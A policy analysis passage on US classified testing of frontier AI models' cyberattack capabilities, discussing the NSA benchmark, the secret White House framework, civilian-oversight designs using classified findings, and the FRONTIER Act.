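How much the developer learns depends on what the agencies consider appropriate to share. The order would allow any of these:

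| What the developer receives | What it can learn | What it could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The label alone | Which side of the threshold the model is on | Almost nothing |
| The label, score and threshold | How close the model came | A score that conflicts with its own tests |
| Results for each stage of an attack | Which abilities led to the label | Particular stages, by repeating them on its own simulated networks |
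| Tasks and records, for cleared staff only | Whether the test worked as intended | Errors in the tasks |

A developer that receives only the label cannot tell whether its model's result was clear-cut or due to chance. Suppose the benchmark had 20 independent tasks and covered any model that solved at least 12. A model with a 55% chance of solving each task is just below that 60% threshold, but it would still solve 12 or more about 41% of the time. The agencies could reduce the effect of chance by running the test repeatedly, but the developer would not know whether they had.

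The NSA's test might also be faulty. AISI disclosed its own configuration error in Zero Energy, but if the NSA's test had a similar error, the developer would depend on the NSA to find it.

The order provides no appeal and creates no right that a company could enforce against the government in court. A developer might have a claim under another law, but it would have to argue without seeing the evidence. On 3 August, five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner, wrote to the administration to ask what appeal or remedy developers would have, which agencies would classify models as national security risks, and whether independent experts would take part. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

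A developer could give the NSA its own test results and ask for another run. It could also send a cleared employee to examine the tasks, but she couldn't tell the engineers who built the model what she found.

In the Federation of American Scientists paper that objects to the lack of outside checks, Mingyan Liu proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and the developers they would assess do not fund them. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

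These centres are less independent of the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, which funds much of their work. That need not stop them from criticising the NSA. Carnegie Mellon University, which runs one of the centres Liu suggests, found in its evaluation of the Pentagon's 2011 pilot that the NSA's data had added little. But the Pentagon did not publish the evaluation. An assessor whose reports stay secret could correct the NSA's mistakes without giving anyone else a reason to trust the result.

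### The unpublished August framework

On Monday 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. It would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials told a few technology companies that the government would not publish the framework. Officials also planned a public event to promote it, according to people familiar with the meeting cited in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

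Most of what is public comes from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework covers closed models (those whose developers keep control of them) if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. One person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

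Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible, which leaves the developer little time to act on a bad result. Anthropic and NNSA needed about four months to turn a year of nuclear testing into a working safeguard, while the review lasts at most 30 days. Testing earlier versions would give developers more warning, but it would also let them see how each change affected the label and gradually work out the threshold.

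During the review, models would stay in high-security environments that log all access, and the company's employees would face limits on using them. These limits could stop staff from relying on a powerful model before anyone has checked it, which many earlier proposals would not have prevented. But they could also shut out the company's testers during the last weeks before release.

Large developers had some influence on the terms. Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google saw a draft and sent joint comments, according to Campus Technology. They asked to keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a model, without government interference, and the White House agreed. Smaller companies had no such opportunity. Some in the industry told Semafor that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew little about.

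Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, criticized the framework, arguing that a rulebook does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears overregulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, sponsor of a bill for civilian-led oversight, said it belonged in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned". A Semafor columnist compared the framework to a secret car safety test, but suspected that the government had little to hide yet because it was still working out how to test the models.

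Officials have mostly avoided the question of secrecy in their replies. A White House official told Axios that the framework "was complete by the deadline" and that talks with industry about next steps were under way. In October, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross warned against overregulating AI and called for closer work with companies, according to *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026). That may reassure Thierer, but it does not address the concerns of people who want to read the rules.

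There are good reasons to hide part of the system. Detailed hacking tests could show attackers what to practise, and a developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it. But the order classifies only the benchmarking process and does not require the framework around it to be secret. The government could publish who may submit a model, how long a review takes, what the label leads to and how to request a retest without revealing any of the tasks.

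At least one review has taken place. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the administration had examined the company's Astra model before its expected release. He called the process productive. The article does not cover the result or whether the review changed anything.

### Open-weight models and access for the NSA

The White House told major developers in August that the testing programme would not include open-weight models. Excluding them makes sense for early access, since Chinese developers are unlikely to send the NSA their models a month before release. But companies working with open weights told Nolan they were unsure whether they could submit a model, and some feared that customers would prefer closed models with apparent government approval.

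The exclusion also leaves out models that attackers can run without any developer watching. CAISI judged one Chinese open-weight model to be about as capable at hacking as an Anthropic model released four months earlier. The NSA could download and benchmark such a model, because section 3(a) applies to AI models in general. It could then compare open and closed models on the same classified benchmark, which would be useful to civilian evaluators even if they couldn't see the tasks.

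The NSA's interest goes beyond testing. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. He reported many conversations with leading developers but did not name them or say whether any had provided an unreleased model. Access might mean using a company's ordinary service, running a copy of a model on government computers, or testing a model's effect on classified networks.

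The New York Times, as cited by Defense One, reported that the NSA was experimenting with Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of US military networks, and examining how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. This work should improve the benchmark, because the NSA's staff would learn what the model does against real targets. It also gives the NSA an interest in the outcome, since an agency that uses a model in its own operations might prefer that the developer leave certain abilities in place, or that other people get the model later. There is no evidence that this has influenced a designation, but outsiders could not easily detect it.

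### NSPM-11 and threat intelligence on conditions

Three days after the order, Trump issued NSPM-11, which replaced President Biden's memorandum. Its section 4(c) calls for partnerships with companies by 3 October, through the NSA's AI Security Center. According to the White House, besides threat intelligence and joint red-teaming, these may include help vetting staff, security research that companies cannot do alone, and support like that given to military suppliers.

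The model for that support is the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with private companies, mostly military suppliers, and includes the AI Security Center. The NSA and its suppliers both benefit when the agency keeps thieves out of the suppliers' networks.

An AI developer would be in a more awkward position than a military supplier, because the director of the agency giving it threat intelligence also decides whether its model is covered. If a joint red-teaming exercise exposed a dangerous ability, nothing in the memorandum would stop the NSA from using the result to designate the model. That might be sensible for safety, but a developer that expected it would be less willing to show the NSA its model's worst behaviour.

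Section 3(b) also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to prevent the use of, disable, or materially change an AI system on which American forces depend without the government's knowledge and approval. A developer that reserved the right to cut off a military customer for breaking its terms could violate this policy. Crowell & Moring expects the policies to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

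Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year, for reasons that include testing arrangements and sharing threat intelligence. They must report each exception to two senior White House advisers within 30 days. A company in a dispute with the Pentagon could therefore keep receiving warnings about hackers, but only temporarily and with the White House's knowledge.

The exception may exist because cutting off warnings to an AI developer would mainly help whoever was trying to steal from it. Even so, the developer would have reason to avoid a dispute over an unrelated contract. The rule applies only to contracts, so a partnership consisting of free briefings might continue. But a company that lost all its classified contracts could also lose the justification for its facility clearance, and then its staff could no longer receive classified briefings.

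Section 5(b) could also help with the shortage of cleared experts. It directs the Office of Personnel Management to start setting up an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of specialists from outside government, which resembles LawAI's proposal to clear experts in advance and keep them on standby. If the government invited university researchers as well as company staff, it could draw independent reviewers for the benchmark from the reserve.

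### What existed after the October deadline

By early December 2026, the government appeared not to have announced any partnership under section 4(c). Agencies could have signed some privately, because the memorandum does not require them to publish partnerships.

In public examples, information and access have moved mainly from companies to the government. Before October, OpenAI had submitted Astra for review and the NSA was using Mythos. On 2 December the NSA announced that AI companies had told it about new weaknesses in some encryption. No public example shows the NSA giving a developer threat intelligence that led the developer to change one of its own hacking tests. The difference may exist partly because a company can say that it submitted a model but may not be free to mention a classified briefing.

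### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new AI task force. He said it would reach out to consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology, ending on 12 February 2027.

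The group agreed to commission the president's science advisers to write a report on AI risk. It will cover cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and control of the models. Members discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the group's vice chairs, is to build a system for laboratories to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards). The leaders warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The reports could give test designers valuable evidence about how attackers use models, if civilian evaluators can see them. The warning might also make companies careful about what they write down.

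Clayton is also the Director of National Intelligence, and in that role he settles disputes between intelligence agencies over tearlines. This could help developers, because the person responsible for the government's dealings with AI companies can also overrule an agency that is withholding a finding they need. But a developer cannot start such a dispute itself, and the task force's published plans do not mention sending threat intelligence to test teams.

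On 3 December task force members met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, the six companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety. The companies promised to appoint outside auditors and set up their own safety monitoring teams by 31 December, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aimed to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. The auditors will work for the companies and have no stated right to see the classified benchmark, so they could not check the NSA's assessments.

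### The example finding in the classified benchmark

The NSA could use the example finding here without a tearline by building the state group's time of 4 days into the benchmark. As before, the developer's model also takes 4 days, and the public estimate for a skilled team is 20 days.

The label depends on how the agencies use the figure. The table compares three rules they might adopt and includes a weakened version of the model that takes 6 days.

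| Possible rule for a covered model | Full model, 4 days | Weakened model, 6 days |
|---|---|---|
| At least doubles the state group's speed | 4 ÷ 4 = 1, not covered | 4 ÷ 6 = 0.7, not covered |
| At least doubles a skilled team's speed | 20 ÷ 4 = 5, covered | 20 ÷ 6 = 3.3, covered |
| Matches or beats the state group's time | 4 days against 4, covered | 6 days against 4, not covered |

If the NSA tells the developer only that the full model is covered, the developer might assume that the model helps state hackers and focus on blocking them. But the finding suggests that state hackers gain nothing at this stage, as long as they would do no better with the model than it does alone. Under either of the rules that cover the model, the concern is that ordinary skilled attackers would become much faster, so the developer would need safeguards aimed at them.

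The developer also would not know how far to weaken the model. A version that took 6 days would avoid the label if the threshold were the state group's time, but if the threshold were twice a skilled team's speed, the model would have to take more than 10 days, half the team's 20.

The agencies have a reason not to explain the rule. If the developer knew that the threshold was the state group's time, and learned that the 4-day model was covered and the 6-day version was not, it could work out that the group takes at least 4 days and less than 6. A vaguer explanation, such as "covered because of the help it gives to skilled attackers who are not state groups", would tell the developer whom to guard against without revealing a state group's time. The NSA would have to approve its wording for release, just as it would a tearline, and the developer would have to trust the explanation.

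## Whether agencies can supply knowledge without deciding

Critics of Executive Order 14409 want a civilian body, not the NSA, to use the agencies' knowledge to decide which models reach the threshold. The main question in the dispute is how freely a civilian can decide without seeing all the evidence.

### The argument on each side

The case for separating the supply of secrets from oversight has four premises:

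1. An AI cyber assessment depends on facts about attackers and on a choice about how much danger to accept.
2. Security agencies know some of the facts better than anyone else, but they have no special knowledge about how much danger to accept.
3. An agency can put a finding into a form that improves the assessment without revealing sources and methods.
4. The civilian who receives the finding is free to disregard it.

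The opposing case accepts most of this but denies the last premise:

1. When a model is close to a threshold, one fact can settle the decision.
2. The agency alone holds that fact, and it chooses whether to release it, when, and in what words.
3. An official who cannot examine the evidence has no good grounds for rejecting it, and she would take the blame if she ignored a warning that proved right.
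4. In such cases the agency therefore decides, whoever signs the order.

The opposing case is persuasive about models near a threshold, but many models are not near one. Suppose a civilian body adopts the rule from the example finding, that a model needs extra safeguards if its uplift is more than twofold. If a model takes 4 days, the public baseline of 20 days already gives a fivefold uplift, and the classified figure for the state group's unaided time would change the answer only if it were 8 days or less. If a model takes 12 days, the public baseline gives an uplift of 1.7, and only a group slower than 24 days could change the answer. The official can work out these ranges before she asks the agency. The agency has power over the decision only when its finding could plausibly fall on the other side of the threshold, and in those cases it matters how much of the finding she can check.

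### Four designs

In a **sealed test run by civilians**, the agency writes the tasks, scoring rules and baselines and loads them onto a computer in a secure room. A civilian evaluator connects the model, starts the test and receives only a verdict. Uncleared staff cannot watch, because the record of the model's attack would reveal the tasks. In the example, the computer compares the model's 4 days with the state group's 4 days and reports that the uplift is no more than twofold.

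The evaluator can test the computer with models whose abilities she already knows. If a weakened model took 20 days and the verdict was still "above twofold", the hidden baseline would have to be more than 40 days, double the public estimate, and she would have good reason to suspect a fault.

**The agency can mark a civilian threat model.** The evaluator writes down her assumptions about attackers, and the agency marks the wrong ones without explaining why. If she writes "the fastest state group needs 20 days", she learns little from a mark, because the true figure could be higher or lower. If she writes "every state group needs more than 8 days", a mark means that at least one group needs 8 days or less. The uplift for that group is then at most 8 ÷ 4 = 2, so the model does not need safeguards because of that group.

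If an agency marks only the wrong assumptions, an unmarked one could be right, or the agency might not know or might not be willing to say. The agency should therefore label every assumption "wrong", "no evidence against" or "cannot answer". It would also have to limit the number of questions it answers, since ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to work out a classified number of days between 1 and 1,000.

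**Cleared civilian officials** at a body such as CAISI read the classified report, question the analysts and make the decision themselves. They can learn details that a single figure leaves out. Suppose the report's "4 days" is the middle of three observed operations that took 3, 4 and 9 days. The uplift in the slowest case is 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25, which is above the threshold, so the officials would have to decide whether to plan for the group's usual pace or its slowest. In the other designs, the agency might make that judgement about risk without anyone noticing.

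**The agency could release only a corrected threshold**, announcing that a model is a concern if it completes the stage in less than 2 days. Anyone can apply this threshold, and the 4-day model passes. But the threshold combines the group's secret baseline of 4 days with a rule that a model is a concern if it is more than twice as fast as the group. If the agency supplies the baseline and also chooses the rule, it is exercising oversight. If civilians publish the rule and the agency announces the threshold, any reader can double the 2 days to recover the baseline. The agency could round the threshold, but it would then flag some harmless models or miss some dangerous ones.

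The announcement would also have to specify which kind of attacker its threshold applies to. The equivalent threshold for an ordinary skilled team is 20 ÷ 2 = 10 days. If the 2-day threshold applied to everyone, a model that made such teams five times faster would not trigger safeguards, because they would still need 4 days.

| Design | What the civilian decision-maker can check | What she must take on trust |
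|---|---|---|
| Sealed test | Whether repeated runs agree and known models get sensible verdicts | That the tasks resemble real intrusions and the hidden baseline is right |
| Marked threat model | Whether the marks fit publicly known break-ins | That each mark is honest, and that "cannot answer" is not hiding something |
| Cleared officials | The evidence in the file | That the file is complete |
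| Corrected threshold | The arithmetic, if civilians chose the rule | The number itself |

Officials with security clearances have to take less on trust than they would under any of the other designs, but everyone else then has to trust the officials. The other designs suit a small evaluator with few cleared staff, or one whose staff are mostly foreign nationals.

### Selective supply

Under all four designs, an agency can mislead civilians by leaving out facts, even if everything it says is true. In the AI-ISAC example, if the agency reported that the state group needs 4 days unaided but omitted that it needs only 1 day with the model, a civilian would drop the safeguards even though the uplift is fourfold. An agency could use such omissions to keep a model widely available or to have it held back.

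The evaluator can reduce the risk by asking the same questions about every model and every stage of an intrusion, before anyone knows which answers will matter. The evaluator should also publish how often the agency declined to answer. A law could require agencies to hand over results that conflict with the civilian assessment, as the 2024 memorandum's 30-day rule did in part. None of these measures would reveal a report that the agency never mentioned, which only someone with access to the agency's files could find.

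### Secret vulnerabilities and the Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a software maker about an undisclosed vulnerability or keep it secret. The White House published the current charter in November 2017. An agency that finds or obtains an unreported flaw submits it to a board with members from the CIA, the Pentagon, the Justice Department, and civilian departments including Commerce, Treasury, Energy and Homeland Security. The board weighs how many people use the product and how likely adversaries are to find the flaw against the flaw's value for intelligence, policing or military operations. The charter favours disclosure unless there is an overriding reason for secrecy. If the members cannot agree, they vote.

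The NSA runs the board's secretariat, and flaws covered by agreements with foreign or private partners can bypass the ordinary vote. The public can barely judge the results. An unclassified report for the 2023 fiscal year gave the number of flaws disclosed (39) but not the number the government kept secret.

AI testing sharpens the conflict. If a model finds a flaw that the NSA is using to access a foreign network, a full report of the test could end that access. The agency would have a motive to leave similar tasks out of a sealed test, or to describe the model's skill as unremarkable.

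But a flaw that a model can find is a poor one to keep secret, since anyone with a comparable model may soon find it too. The charter already directs the board to consider that likelihood. Evaluators can also avoid much of the problem by running models against real products in unclassified tests and reporting every flaw to the product's maker. The charter exempts flaws found in open, unclassified government research from the vote, and that exemption would probably cover such tests at CAISI.

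The process would not apply to the example finding, which is about speed, and intelligence officials alone decide whether to release it. A board on which Commerce had a vote could weigh the release of findings about tradecraft and timing, as the existing board weighs flaws. Agencies would object that a finding, unlike a flaw in a product, may expose a human source. The board could meet that objection by deciding only whether a sanitised version should exist and leaving the wording to the agency.

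### Civilians who already judge secret matters

People without clearances cannot fully check any of the four designs. The usual answer is to let cleared civilians check on their behalf, and several American bodies already do this kind of work.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear power stations, comes closest to what an AI overseer would do. Intelligence agencies supply facts about terrorists, which the commission's cleared staff study, but the commissioners decide how strong an attack a power station must be able to repel. The commission publishes a general description of that attack and withholds details such as the number of attackers. It tests each station's guards with a mock assault at least every three years.

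In 2006 the GAO, Congress's audit office, reviewed how the commission had revised the requirement after the attacks of September 2001. It found the process generally logical, but staff had changed some proposals after hearing from the industry, which made them appear to be judging what companies could afford to defend against. The commissioners also lacked clear criteria for what a private guard force could reasonably be expected to handle. A civilian AI regulator would face similar pressure from developers, so separating it from the NSA would not by itself make it independent.

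The GAO is a precedent, because its cleared auditors examine secret programmes and publish what they can. In 2018 it reported that, in tests of American weapon systems, one two-person team gained access to a system within an hour and full control within a day. The report did not name the system or the flaws. An auditor can therefore publish timings from secret hacking tests, and the public would need such timings from an audit of the classified benchmark.

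Intelligence work is harder for the GAO to examine. A 2011 directive from the Director of National Intelligence generally keeps information about collection operations and intelligence analysis out of GAO reviews and leaves those subjects to the intelligence committees of Congress. The NSA could argue that the benchmark's baselines count as intelligence analysis. Congress could avoid that argument by giving the GAO explicit access to the benchmark.

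Cleared civilians can contradict the NSA in public, as the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board did in 2014. It examined the agency's bulk collection of American telephone records, which officials had defended as valuable, and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. But in January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, which left it unable to act as a full board. Because a president can disable it in this way, such a board gives weak protection when it reviews decisions made by the president's own officials.

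### Who should lead

The argument over which agency should test models began before the June order. Shortly before the order, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* reported that the administration appeared to prefer the intelligence agencies, and cited a Washington Post report that those agencies and the Commerce Department were at odds over the work. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models that could be used for hacking and defence, but he also wanted Commerce to have a role.

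Early access is a weaker demand than leadership and is compatible with all four designs. The main argument for leadership is skill. Horizon describes the NSA as having one of the government's strongest pools of technical cyber talent, while CISA lost about a third of its staff in a year. Some officials would also apply the idea beyond hacking. In 2025 Michael Kratsios of the White House suggested that the Energy Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could evaluate the risks of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

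According to Horizon, OpenAI and others in the industry argued publicly that CAISI, a civilian body, should keep its evaluation work and take a more central role. OpenAI can discuss unclassified results with all of its engineers, and foreign customers may trust a civilian tester more than a spy agency. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in a tester that cannot block its releases, so its support for CAISI does not prove that CAISI would be an effective overseer.

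*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, bases its case on accountability, including who sets the criteria for access to models, whether they are published, and what recourse there is for those who don't meet them. It contrasts the classified American threshold with the European Union's AI Office, which can demand information and evaluate models under published legal powers. But AI companies are reluctant to give a regulator access. Moving tests to a civilian body with legal powers may therefore make them less candid, which is one reason to keep CAISI's voluntary testing apart from any power to penalise developers.

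The White House has moved towards combining the roles. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the intelligence director who heads the AI task force, now also leads broad domestic discussions of technology and economic policy. In October he said the public wants to know that "the government is the cop on the beat" (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, 2026), and he was considering mandatory incident reports. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Clayton has pointed to financial regulators' methods of managing risk as a model, and that Representative Lori Trahan objects that his task force lacks a lasting strategy authorised by Congress.

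Congress has several rival proposals. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Intelligence officials would only advise the civilian department making the decision. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would put mandatory testing in the Energy Department, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Energy is a civilian department with its own secrets, cleared scientists and classified laboratories, so it would depend less on the NSA's goodwill. But it would also hold the evidence and make the decision, the arrangement critics dislike at the NSA.

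### The FRONTIER Act

Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues from both parties on 23 July 2026 to put oversight of advanced AI in a civilian agency (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

An earlier draft from June would have relied on CAISI. LawAI notes that the draft would have moved CAISI out of NIST and made it a quasi-regulator. Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) proposed funding CAISI at $100 million a year, up from $15 million by its count, and expected it to collaborate with intelligence agencies. The July bill instead gives the main powers to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

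Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out how the bill as introduced would work. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its duties grow with the size of the developer:

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish a risk framework, have an annual audit |
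| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed private verifier for continuing assessment |

The verifier would have access to the company's unredacted records. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then restrict the model under a provisional order lasting up to 45 days or a final order lasting up to 90. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. This would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

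The NSA therefore could not stop a release on that ground, though it could keep running its benchmark. The bill might not have prevented the June export controls on Anthropic's models, because Commerce could argue that it had imposed them on other grounds.

The bill counts a cyber risk as catastrophic if, among other things, a model's help with a cyber weapon is not publicly available and could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. People without clearances can investigate what is publicly available, but agencies know more about whether a particular group could turn the model's help into a disaster. The summary gives intelligence agencies no role and the verifiers no access to classified findings. In the example, a verifier would use the public baseline and report a fivefold uplift for every attacker. The NSA could correct that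 figure only informally, by persuading the Secretary.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) could accommodate cleared officials without changing who decides. It already provides for expert panels to advise the Under Secretary on licensing verifiers. Congress could allow similar panels, with clearances, to examine classified evidence before an emergency order. Congress would also have to settle how a developer could contest an order based on evidence it may not see. Judges can read classified evidence in private, but a company cannot fully reply without knowing what the evidence contains.

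Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill leaves the initial decision to release a dangerous model to the developer, though it credits the bill for the power to halt deployment. Any government review that can block releases would also need enough staff, as the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted about a separate proposal for mandatory CAISI evaluations. Under that proposal, developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, so the review would constrain them only to the extent that CAISI could keep up with releases. Waiting for an agency to sanitise a finding could use up much of the time allowed.

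The bill went to two House committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in Energy and Commerce. On 19 November Trahan released a revised summary, but not the full text, of a version that would let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Politico reported that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, she would have to reintroduce it in the next one, where Democrats will control both chambers. President Trump could still veto it.
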